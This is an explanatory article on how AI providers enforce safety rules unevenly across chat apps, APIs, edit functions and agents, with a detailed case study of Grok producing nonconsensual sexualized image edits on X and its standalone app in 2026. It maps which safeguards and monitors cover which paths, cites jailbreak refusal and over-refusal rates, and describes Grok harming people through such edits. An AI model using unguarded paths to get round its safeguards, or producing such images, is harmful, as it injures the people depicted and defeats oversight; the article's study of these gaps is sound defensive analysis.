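# Inconsistent safety enforcement across the entry paths into one AI product

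## What are the entry paths into an AI product, and where do its safeguards sit?

Inconsistent safety enforcement occurs when an AI provider enforces a rule on one route into its product but less often, or not at all, on another. Companies that build large AI models usually offer them in several ways. One model may answer questions in its maker's own app, work inside another firm's customer-service software, alter photographs when a user presses an edit button, and send emails on a user's behalf. An entry path is any route by which a request reaches a model. A safeguard is anything that stops or changes a harmful response. Safeguards sit partly inside the model and partly in the software around it. Because that software differs from path to path, a request refused on one path can succeed on another.

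### The paths

Someone who opens ChatGPT or Claude to ask for help with a birthday dinner is using the consumer interface, which is the provider's own website or app, with all the checks it adds around the model. Developers use the API (application programming interface), which lets their software call the model directly. A travel agency might use the API to forward its customers' questions to a model, and the customers may never learn whose model replied.

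Other paths start from existing content, and their output is called derived content. An edit function changes the existing content, as when a user uploads a holiday photo and asks to have a stranger removed from the background. A continue function extends it, for example by adding the next page of a story or the next ten seconds of a clip. The first version of OpenAI's video model could extend an existing video or fill in missing frames, according to the *Sora System Card*. A remix function turns existing work, often another person's, into a new version, for example by replacing the dancer in a dance clip with a cat.

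Finally, an agent uses tools to carry out a task. When asked to arrange a meeting, it reads a calendar, picks a time and sends the invitations. Each step is a tool call, an instruction from the model to outside software.

These paths overlap, and a list of the buttons on a screen would miss some of them. OpenAI's API reference *Images* gives separate addresses for creating an image, editing one and making a variation of one (a function that OpenAI has deprecated). OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* also describes an interface in which a language model runs the conversation and, by default, chooses whether to draw a new picture or edit the last one. A user who types "now make it look realistic" cannot know which will happen.

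### The layers, in the order a request meets them

A message in a chat app typically passes through six layers of protection, though real systems run some of them in parallel or more than once.

Account and age checks come before any check of what the user writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes stricter limits on sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods, among other things, for users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18. On the API, the equivalent check applies to the developer. Organizations may have to verify themselves before they can use OpenAI's image models, which tells OpenAI who the developer is but gives it no information about the person using the developer's app.

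The system prompt comes next. It is text that a product's operator places before the conversation to steer the model. Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps all use system prompts, but Anthropic notes in *System prompts* that its updates to them "do not apply to the Claude API". The text also varies between chats within the apps. Anthropic publishes the version it uses in some chats with web search off, but not the versions it uses in other chats.

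The input classifier is a separate automated filter that checks the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how this works for images. A language model first compares the request with policy and can refuse it before the image model starts. A second monitor then checks all the text and any uploaded images. The system also analyzes the images and prompt together, because a harmless photograph and a harmless sentence can combine to produce a malicious edit.

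If the request passes, the model itself may still decline. This trained tendency to refuse is present wherever that version of the model runs. OpenAI measures it with the production safeguards switched off, so that the other layers do not inflate the result. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusals), compared with 59% for its predecessor. A path that still ran the older model would have only that model's weaker refusals.

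An output classifier checks the result before the user sees it. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card lists output frames, audio transcripts and scene descriptions among the material the company's safety models examine. For text, OpenAI sometimes starts earlier, with classifiers that monitor patterns of activity inside the model as it writes. When those patterns suggest harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a second check determines whether to block it.

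These outer filters matter more for some subjects than for others. OpenAI tested its image system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, so the results don't describe everyday traffic. For sexual content, the larger of the two Images 2.5 models produced a safe picture in only 10.4% of cases; the moderation stack blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% got through. For political content, the model's own output was safe 90.4% of the time. A path without the moderation stack would therefore lose nearly all its protection against sexual content, but much less against political content.

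The last layer is monitoring that can act after the response has gone out. OpenAI escalates accounts that reach certain risk thresholds to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human one, and can restrict or ban them. The company says these thresholds "vary by product surface". On the API, a developer with many customers can attach an optional safety identifier to each request, so that OpenAI can act against one customer instead of the whole application.

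### What travels with the model

Of the six layers, only the trained refusal comes with the model automatically. The others belong to a product, or reach a new product only if somebody connects them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* made the same distinction in 2023, separating improvements in the image model from additional mitigations such as ChatGPT's refusals and prompt classifiers.

The division isn't clean, because some trained behavior depends on a signal from outside the model. OpenAI trained Astra to apply tighter boundaries to teenagers, but the model can do so only when it receives information that the user is, or probably is, under 18. Similarly, the company has to switch on a more cautious refusal boundary for high-risk accounts. The model has these trained behaviors on every entry path, but the information that triggers them may be missing on some.

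Monitoring, by contrast, depends on how each interface works. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a monitor that looks for actions outside the user's instructions. It covers ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the Responses API, the newer of OpenAI's two main developer interfaces. It does not cover the older one, Chat Completions, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For Responses API requests that lack a lasting conversation identifier, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot link the steps or pause the conversation. When the monitor does pause a task, ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops.

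An older test shows roughly how much one product layer can contribute. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), on image generation, describes an automated test that the company built from thousands of hostile conversations by human testers. With prompt and output blocking alone, 95.5% of results stayed within policy. Adding the chat model's refusals raised this to 97.1%, but it also increased over-refusal, the blocking of requests that the provider's own rules permit, from 5.9% to 14.4% of permitted requests in the test. A path that sends prompts straight to an image model has no chat model in front of it, so based on these figures it would probably let through somewhat more harmful content and considerably more legitimate work.

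### One request on four paths

Suppose a small drinks company wants a picture of a famous footballer holding its energy drink, with a caption in which he recommends it, though he has never heard of it. The request is relatively mild, but a filter can't judge it by the famous name alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI moved from blanket restrictions on public figures to an opt-out for GPT-4o's images. OpenAI's current image safeguards still aim to catch "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", so a check has to recognize the false endorsement.

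In a chat app, the model reads the whole request, including the invented recommendation. It can decline or suggest a fictional athlete. If it does neither, the filters on the prompt and on the finished picture can each still block the image.

If the company instead uses a marketing tool that sends the same sentence to an image API, neither the chat model nor the provider's system prompt is involved. OpenAI says it filters all prompts and generated images on this path too, although developers can choose between a standard setting and a less restrictive one. The standard setting mainly limits age-inappropriate material, so the choice might make no difference to a fake endorsement. A larger change is that the provider sees the marketing tool's account and may know nothing about the drinks company.

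With an image edit, the company starts with a real photograph of the footballer holding a water bottle and asks for the bottle to be replaced with a can. Neither the photograph nor the instruction is a problem on its own, so only a check that considers both together can detect that the edit would show a real person advertising something. No check can detect a slogan that the company adds later in other software.

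A user might ask an agent only to promote the drink to football fans, which is not an objectionable request. The endorsement then appears partway through the task, in a tool call that the model writes. A filter on the user's message would not catch it, and neither would a filter on the agent's final message, which reports only that the post is scheduled. OpenAI's agent evaluations therefore score the model's actions as well as its final response.

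The table illustrates which checks could run in each case for a hypothetical provider.

| Check | Chat | API | Image edit | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and age | User's account, perhaps an age estimate | Developer's account; end user often unknown | Same as the app or API that hosts the edit function | Account that started the task |
| System prompt | Provider's | Developer's, or none | Often none | Provider's or developer's |
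| Input classifier | On the message | On the message, perhaps at another setting | Useful only if it covers photo and instruction together | On the first instruction; on web pages and files only if connected |
| Trained refusal | Yes | Yes, if a language model handles the request | Yes, if a language model handles the request | Yes, but it must extend to actions |
| Output classifier | On the reply or picture | On the reply or picture, perhaps at another setting | On the new picture | On the closing message; on tool calls only if connected |
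| Later monitoring | Across the user's conversations | By developer; by end user if the developer supplies an identifier | Across successive edits, if the system links them | Across the whole chain of actions, if the system links them |

### Three differences that look alike

When two paths treat the same request differently, the provider may have a different rule for each. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organizations that it has verified, and the model has the same capabilities as the generally available Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Such a rule can have a large effect. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access program for cyber defenders, Astra completed 92% of test tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit (code demonstrating that a security flaw is real), compared with 2.4% without the program. A declared difference is one that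 the provider chose, justified and published.

An enforcement gap exists when the same rule covers two paths but the provider applies it to the same request more often on one than on the other. A path can lack a layer without showing a gap if another layer catches the same requests. Two paths with identical filters can still enforce a rule unevenly if one passes less information to the filter, as in the image edit above. The absence of OpenAI's monitor from Chat Completions is a known difference in coverage, but whether it produces an enforcement gap has to be measured, as an audit at McGill University did for chat apps and APIs.

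The two paths may also lead to different models under one product name. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the copying of models went automatically to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. A tester who finds one answer vaguer than another may have compared two models and learned little about how either path enforces a rule.

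From outside, these cases are hard to tell apart. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer complained that the image API, even on its less restrictive setting, refused requests that ChatGPT always fulfilled. The developer reasoned that either the model was producing bad pictures or the API's filters were far stricter than the app's, but couldn't tell which from the error message. One person's complaint proves little about the whole system, but it runs against the common assumption that the API is always the less restricted path.

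### Complete mediation and the unprotected path

Computer security has dealt with a similar problem for half a century. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", published by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder in 1975, set out eight design principles. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every protected object, by whatever route the access comes, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when designers are apt to forget the check. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, since the circumstances may have changed.

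Both corollaries apply to AI products with little adjustment. An API request without an end-user identifier has a poorly identified source. An edit function that accepts an image because the system approved it once relies on a remembered result. Saltzer and Schroeder also explained that such flaws last because ordinary use does not include attempts at improper access, so nobody finds the unguarded route by accident.

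The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of software and hardware flaws that the nonprofit MITRE maintains, lists the failure to follow this principle as *CWE-638*. *CWE-424*, "Improper Protection of Alternate Path", falls under that entry and covers products that do not sufficiently protect every path to a restricted function. Its example is a document-sharing tool that hid certain folders from its listings but still delivered the files inside to anyone who requested them directly. *CWE-288* is narrower and concerns authentication, the step in which a user proves who they are. One of its examples is an API that let attackers guess passwords without the lockouts that the graphical interface imposed.

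An edit button that skips a check present in chat resembles CWE-424. CWE-288 would apply only if the missing check were a login. Both entries date from 2006 and were not written with chatbots in mind. The analogy is limited because a file system can look up whether a user may open a file, whereas a classifier estimates whether a picture is a fake endorsement and is sometimes wrong. Complete mediation can guarantee that a check runs on every path, but not that it gives the same answer on each. It is therefore necessary but not sufficient for parity, which means that a rule holds equally well on every path it is meant to cover.

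For CWE-288, MITRE recommends that designers send all access through a single choke point. For CWE-638, it similarly recommends finding every route to the sensitive resource and, if possible, making them all use one shared interface that performs the check. xAI did roughly the reverse when it restricted image editing in its chatbot Grok one path at a time. In an AI product, the model itself is the closest thing to a ready-made choke point, provided that every path runs the same version. But the model often has no information about who is making a request, and it cannot track what happens to an image after generating it, so providers put many of their checks elsewhere.

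## What happened when Grok's image editing was restricted one path at a time?

In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's image tools on one entry path while leaving them open on others. xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, then owned X, the social network where the trouble began. Reporters and researchers tested Grok repeatedly during those weeks, so the public record shows in some detail where requests to undress someone in a photograph failed and where they still worked.

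### The reply account

Grok's image generation and editing features reached all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). On X, the most visible way to use them was to reply to another person's post, tag the @Grok reply account and ask for a change to the photograph. Grok then published the result in the same conversation. Gizmodo reported that from late December, some users did this to make sexualized images of people without their consent.

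xAI had marketed Grok from the outset as willing to answer "spicy" questions that most other systems reject. The Virginia lawsuit says that Grok's published system prompt told it to "assume good intent" and placed minimal restrictions on sexual content. If so, that layer gave little protection wherever it applied, and a good deal depended on the model's own refusals and on whatever filters surrounded each path.

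Of several attempts to count the images, the most detailed came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 pictures from more than 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly on X, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The sample covered December 29 to January 9, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so it mostly describes the period before any restriction. With the help of AI classification, CCDH judged 12,995 of the sampled pictures to be sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65% of the sample, which scales up to about 3 million of all the pictures posted.

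Each sampled picture therefore represents about 230 on X. The sample is large enough that chance could move the total of 3 million by only about 1% either way. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children is less certain because it rests on roughly 100 sampled pictures, and chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Classification errors, including errors about age, would add to that uncertainty. CCDH also did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. An unknown share of the sexualized pictures in its total were therefore edits of real people made without their consent.

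Other counts were lower but of the same order of magnitude. The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women on X in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour. CCDH's figure works out to about 11,400 an hour, but it includes men and children as well as women. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) cites researcher Genevieve Oh's count of about 6,700 an hour over 24 hours. Differences in definitions and dates could explain much of the spread.

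CCDH and the Times both counted pictures that Grok posted on X. Neither could see what people made in the standalone app or on the Grok website, where results stay private unless the user shares them. The published counts therefore cover only Grok's posts on X and can't be used to compare that path with the others.

### January 8 and 9: a paywall on replies

X restricted image generation by the reply account to paying users on the night of Thursday, January 8, according to NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction*. By Friday, Grok was showing users the message "image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers". The limit applied to replies but not to all of X. Ars Technica confirmed that people without a subscription could still edit images through X's desktop site, and its article *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block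 free image editing* adds that the X phone app offered the same function on any image. X declined to comment to Ars on whether it would close these routes.

The standalone Grok app also continued to let people generate images without subscribing, according to January 9 reports by Reuters and Bloomberg (*XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026).

A paywall restricts who can send a request but doesn't filter what the request contains. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* reported that anyone paying $8 a month could still tag Grok beneath photographs of women and ask for sexualized versions. Horvath, however, reported for NBC News that the reply account seemed to have stopped making sexualized deepfakes altogether, even for subscribers, while the standalone app, the website and the Grok tab (a page within X for chatting with Grok) still removed clothing from photographs.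 The two reports may describe different hours or different requests. If xAI had already added a content filter to replies, it had not told users, who saw only a message about payment.

The paywall satisfied few of the critics. Nolan reported that lawmakers and victims called it "insulting" and "not effective", and Virginia's lawsuit later argued that the change "simply made that generation profitable". The paywall did make users easier to identify on the path where it applied, because they had to pay. But as Ars Technica pointed out, edits made without publicly prompting Grok stayed out of the public feed. Any count based on Grok's posts would therefore have missed free users who moved to the edit button.

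### January 14: a block on X

On Wednesday, January 14, X announced a second set of restrictions, this time on content (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The two measures it announced differed in reach.

The first restriction barred the Grok account from altering images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that it applied to paying and non-paying users in every jurisdiction. The second was a geoblock, a restriction that depends on the user's location. X said it would stop all users from making pictures of real people in swimwear, underwear or similar clothing through either the reply account or what it called "Grok in X", but only where such images are illegal. TechSpot reported that the United Kingdom was one of those places.

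The wording of X's update left it unclear whether some paths were covered. Gizmodo read the update as covering both the reply account and the Grok tabs on X, which fits the phrase "Grok in X". The phrase might also include the edit button, but X did not name it. The location rule also makes outside testing harder. If a reporter in a country without a relevant law obtained an image in the Grok tab, that would not show that the geoblock had failed, because X had not promised a block in that country.

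There was less ambiguity about the standalone Grok site. Matthews (2026), in the Washington Times, noted that X's post did not mention safety measures for it. The article also relays two tests. Staff at The Verge could still edit images on Thursday, January 15, including one that put Elon Musk, X's owner, in a bikini. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, told WIRED that he could still produce photorealistic nudity on Grok.com, and that Grok Imagine, the company's image and video tool, would put a person from an uploaded photograph in a bikini.

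AI Forensics had by then measured the reply account twice. In a sample of 20,000 images that @Grok generated between December 25 and January 1, about half showed people in minimal attire, most of them women. By January 13 and 14 the share had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The decline began before the announcement or coincided with it, so the filter may already have been running when it was announced. A paywall alone could have reduced the number of images without changing their content much, so the falling share gives some support to Horvath's finding that xAI had tightened the reply account earlier. However, subscribers may also have asked for different things than free users did.

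The same organization found that Grok's website and app could produce images "far more explicit" than Grok on X would, including full nudity and sexual acts. On January 19 it was still finding Grok Imagine content showing people it suspected were minors, and it reported the material to French regulators. The New York Times reported that, after the change, Grok on X largely ignored requests to dress women in bikinis, though it did produce images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The newspaper also reported that Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private.

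The table lists the restrictions and tests for each path. The last column includes a test, published in the weeks after the January announcement, that used photographs of a man.

| Entry path | After January 8–9 | After January 14 | Later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply account on X | Paying users only. Horvath found sexualized edits apparently blocked; 404 Media reported that subscribers could still request them | Block on revealing edits of real people, for all users. The New York Times found bikini requests largely ignored | None in these reports |
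| Edit button on X | Free and working, as Ars Technica confirmed | Not named in X's announcement | None in these reports |
| Grok tab on X | Still removed clothing when Horvath reported | Geoblock where the images are illegal | Undressed a man, as Engadget reported |
| Standalone app | Free, according to Reuters and Bloomberg | No announced change. AI Forensics found nudity and sexual acts | Undressed a man, as Engadget reported |
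| Grok website | Still removed clothing when Horvath reported | No announced change. AI Forensics found nudity and sexual acts | Undressed a man without requiring an account, as Engadget reported |
| API | No test in these reports | No test in these reports | No test in these reports |

Gaps in the table limit the conclusions it can support. Reporters chose the paths that an ordinary user would find, and none of these tests covered xAI's API. No one published a comparison that sent the same photographs and requests to every path from one country on the same day. The reporters showed that certain requests could succeed, sometimes based on a handful of attempts. Only AI Forensics gave a rate before and after the restrictions, and only for the reply account.

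### Men, and the months that followed

X's announcement referred to "real people", which includes men. A reporter who later uploaded photographs of himself found that Grok "readily undresses men", according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Grok put him in bikinis and fetish gear. It edited the pictures for free in the standalone app, in the chatbot interface on X and on the website, where he did not need an account.

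This result differs from the earlier ones because it involves a path on X that the January measures seemed to cover. If Grok in X refused the same edit for women, then the outcome depended on whose body was in the photograph rather than on the entry path. But that comparison relies on other people's tests of images of women, and one man's pictures of himself can't establish how often either request succeeds. He had also consented, though Grok had no reliable way to know that. A location-based block might have applied to some users and not to him. Even so, a lab that tested every path using only photographs of women would have missed his result.

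Reuters found in early February that Grok could still generate deepfake nudes, Social Media Today later reported. In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public Grok Imagine links on Grok.com and found that dozens led to sexualized images and videos, some made without the subject's consent. The people depicted included celebrities and a politician, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Because WIRED examined content already hosted on the website, its review doesn't measure how often Grok refused new requests. The review also weakens the idea that the standalone service was merely private, because anyone with a public link could open the result.

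### What regulators did about the difference

Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain. Both X and xAI replied that day. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. Three days later, it called the new measures for the Grok account "a welcome development" but kept the case open.

On February 3 Ofcom explained why the case did not extend to standalone Grok. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users encounter each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. An image that a chatbot makes without searching the internet is generally outside the Act, unless it is pornographic or users can share it with other users of the chatbot. Ofcom concluded it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok, although it was considering whether xAI had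 broken the rule that pornographic services must check users' ages. An altered photograph that would fall under a platform's safety duties if Grok posted it on X could therefore escape them if Grok produced it in a private session on its own website. Ofcom's explanation doesn't settle how the Act would treat the public links that WIRED found in June.

Two other parts of British law depend less on which path a user takes. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened an investigation into X and xAI that covers both the development and deployment of Grok. On February 6, it also became an offense to create or request an intimate image of another person without their consent. That offense applies to the person who asks, whichever path they use, but it doesn't require developers to make their filters consistent.

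Ofcom then tested X and "Grok on X" in February and March using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that accounts that had not proved their age could, in certain circumstances, still see some age-gated pornography on X. X fixed the problem, which Ofcom considered unrelated to the reports about Grok. Ofcom was still gathering evidence on the remaining duties and aimed to publish another update before the end of the year, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

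The European Union's case is similarly limited to "the deployment of Grok's functionalities into X", according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission announced the case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December.

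In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) argues that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's own service or a system related to it, so X should have included it in its annual risk assessments. None of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot leave integrated services out of their reports at will. Such a ruling would address uneven enforcement across paths more directly than a fine for what appeared on X, but it would still concern risk assessment and would not require identical refusals. An EU ban on AI nudification tools also began to apply in the week she wrote. Because the ban targets tools that undress people, not social networks, it could in principle reach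 the standalone app as well.

In the United States, state officials mostly addressed the developer, xAI. California's attorney general opened an investigation in mid-January and on January 16 demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing nonconsensual intimate images, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). The demand to stop creating them applies to private results as well as public ones. The investigation was continuing a month later, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Thirty-five attorneys general also wrote jointly to xAI. One of their demands, listed in the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, was that all X users be able to control whether Grok can edit their content.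 That control would help on X, but a setting attached to a post may not follow a copy of the photograph to another website.

Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23 under their consumer protection laws. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the operators of X and of Grok of promoting both products as safe. Virginia makes the strongest claim about the difference between paths. In its complaint, it calls X's January statements about its new restrictions "false, deceptive or misleading" and alleges that users could still make nonconsensual sexualized images through the standalone app and website. X's announcement covered only the Grok account and Grok in X, so the dispute may depend on what an ordinary reader would have understood "Grok" to include. No court has ruled on this yet.

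The company's answer to the lawsuits was broader than its January announcement. In a statement quoted by Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, it said that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place "on X or in Grok". It also said that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it takes action against accounts and notifies the police. If that rule already applied in January, nonconsensual nude edits on Grok.com were an enforcement gap. X published the limits of its new block but gave no reason for leaving out the standalone service, so the omission falls short of a declared difference. The geoblock is closer to one, since X openly tied it to local law.

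### Closing the path that drew complaints

Restricting the reply account first made sense because the account posted altered photographs in public conversations, often where the person depicted could see them. AI Forensics' figures suggest that the restrictions there had a substantial effect. Waiting until identical filters were ready everywhere would have let that harm continue for longer.

Public complaints tend to identify the path where other people can see the results. Once replies became harder to use, people could still make the same request elsewhere, but researchers had less of the evidence that had alerted them. The fall on X therefore doesn't show that the total number of such images fell equally. Some users probably gave up, while others may have moved to the app or website. Measuring how many did each would require xAI's records of requests and refusals on every path, before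 and after each change. Complete mediation would have required xAI to list those paths at the outset, so that it could at least decide which to leave open and for how long.

Why xAI left some paths open is harder to establish. Virginia alleges that it was a business decision and that weak safeguards were "a feature". Vergnolle cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which would fit a staff shortage. The company says it was responding to misuse by outsiders. The sequence of restrictions is compatible with all three explanations, and also with a technical one, that the reply account and Grok Imagine used different filters or even different models. Outside tests record only Grok's outputs. The lawsuits could reveal more if the courts order the companies to hand over messages and design documents from those two weeks.

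## Why do paths into the same model end up with different safeguards?

Providers choose some of the differences between paths and document them. Other differences arise when a company builds a check for one product and never connects it to the next. Documentation is good evidence of which settings exist, but it seldom explains why a provider chose them and can't show how well a filter works. Some causes are therefore much better established than others.

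### Leaving checks to developers

Companies that sell API access expect their customers to do part of the safety work. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers are responsible for what they generate with Bedrock and what their own users put into it. AWS supplies filters called guardrails, but a developer has to configure one and name it in the call to the model, according to *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. AWS also leaves logging off by default, so a developer who never turns it on has little to consult after an incident.

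One developer may therefore filter every request to a model while another adds no filters, leaving only AWS's own abuse detection. A company can still enforce the same safeguards across its own teams. Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI* describes an access policy that requires a guardrail on every call.

Companies were less open about this division of labor in 2024. That year, a Proof News journalist used the API to ask Claude whether climate change is a hoax, and it answered that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides". Anthropic's own chatbot emphatically rejected the idea. For earlier articles, Anthropic and Meta had told Proof that the election safeguards on their chatbots did not extend to their APIs. Some companies had also dismissed Proof's findings about inaccurate answers because it had tested through APIs, even though they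 sold those APIs to developers. When Proof asked five companies how their controls differed, only Google replied, saying that it built guardrails for both its consumer app and its developer API.

Anthropic's and Meta's statements to Proof are good evidence that some election safeguards covered only the chatbots. The climate answers are weaker evidence, because the journalist tried only a few questions and a model can answer the same question differently each time. Anthropic also updated the API during the reporting. Before the update, Claude declined to judge whether a journalist should accept a bribe, but afterwards it advised against accepting one.

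Anthropic's commercial terms made developers responsible for evaluating whether the outputs were appropriate. Proof objected that a large company might have the resources to test after every update, but a small developer probably would not. Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, told Proof that companies should at minimum disclose which guardrails they implement and which they leave to developers. Current API documentation discloses some of this.

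### Filters that customers can adjust

When OpenAI launched its first GPT Image model on the API, it said the model had the same guardrails there as in ChatGPT. In the same announcement, it offered developers a less restrictive moderation setting. The API and ChatGPT can therefore start with the same protections and differ once a developer changes that setting.

An older version of Google's guide to the Gemini API described a default that blocked content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the adjustable filters are off unless the developer turns them on, according to Google's *Safety settings*. Google attributes this to the model's "inherent safety", which means that Google relies more on trained refusal and less on the filter. Since trained refusal comes with the model, the change could make paths more alike if the model declines what the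 filter used to block. It also removes a second check on the model's mistakes. Developers can have good reasons for a looser setting. For example, Google says that a developer of video game dialogue may accept more content that the filter rates as dangerous.

Google also sells Gemini through its cloud platform, where the scoring depends on how the customer sets up the filter. Google's *Safety and content filters* distinguishes the probability that a response is harmful from the severity of the harm. By default, a filter set through the API uses both scores, while one set through the web console uses only probability. If a response scored low on probability but high on severity, and both filters were at their most lenient active setting, the API would block it and the console would allow it. The documentation also gives the API's default as off in one place and as blocking from medium upward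 in a later list. A developer who read only the list might believe that a filter was running.

Microsoft is stricter about turning filters off. It says only approved customers can do so for the models it sells directly through Azure, its cloud platform. However, an agent built on one of these models can have its own guardrail, which replaces the model's. In Microsoft's example, a developer sets one violence threshold on the model and another on the agent, but configures no violence check for the agent's tool calls. Only the agent's settings apply, so content passing to or from a tool isn't checked for violence.

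Microsoft's labels could make such a mistake more likely. Its table of thresholds describes "High" as flagging only the most severe content, but also as the most restrictive setting. These descriptions contradict each other, and a developer who relied on the second could loosen a filter while trying to tighten it.

The providers publish these settings, so their existence is not in doubt. Only the providers know how many customers change them.

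### Cloud resellers

Some customers reach a model through a cloud company that adds its own filters. Microsoft says its content filters apply by default to OpenAI models on Azure, whereas the same models on OpenAI's API are subject to OpenAI's checks.

Claude is also available on Azure, through a catalog called Microsoft Foundry. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates that service, whether it runs on Azure's infrastructure or Anthropic's own, and reviews content that its safety systems flag. On Bedrock, AWS does the equivalent work for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, keeping all traffic for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. AWS does not share the retained content with Anthropic, so someone who split a harmful project between the two clouds would leave part of the evidence with Anthropic and part with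 AWS.

Resellers may also lack some of the developer's features. Foundry customers can't use Anthropic's server-side fallback, in which Anthropic's servers pass a request to another model, so they have to build a substitute in their own software. A request that would get an answer from the second model on Anthropic's API may therefore fail on Foundry.

The table compares the defaults on five routes. It covers general-purpose filters and leaves out special terms for individual models.

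| Route | Running by default | What the customer can change | What the customer cannot simply switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image API | Filters on all prompts and generated images | Standard or less restrictive moderation | The filtering itself |
| Google's Gemini API | Built-in protections against core harms | Five adjustable filters, off by default for recent models | Core protections, such as those for child safety |
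| Google's cloud platform | Filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data | Four adjustable filters, off by default for recent models | The two default filters |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, text models | Filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at a medium threshold, plus checks for jailbreaks and protected material | Thresholds and optional checks | The main filters, unless Microsoft approves |
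| AWS's Bedrock | AWS's abuse detection, including a check for child sexual abuse material | Guardrails that the customer configures | The check for child sexual abuse material |

These differences are well documented, but knowing which filters each route has isn't enough to tell which one blocks more harmful requests. That would require testing the same model on both routes.

### Checks that never reach a path

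The clearest documented case of a check attached to an interface is in the older version of the Foundry portal. Many models there have content filtering by default when a developer calls them through Microsoft's Model Inference API. If the developer calls the same deployed model through another API, no filter runs unless the developer adds one separately, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*. Microsoft warns that omitting the filter raises the risk of exposing users to harmful content. The model and its trained refusals are the same either way. Because Microsoft discloses the limit, a careful developer can compensate for it. It is unclear from the warning whether Microsoft intended the difference or had not yet extended the filter.

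There is less evidence that providers reuse filters built for text on images, because they rarely publish how they developed a filter. The closest evidence is Azure's default settings for image generation. Microsoft lists checks for sexual content and violence on both the prompt and the finished picture, but it lists checks for public figures and deceptive images of political candidates only on the prompt. Prompt checks don't examine the picture, which is where the likeness appears.

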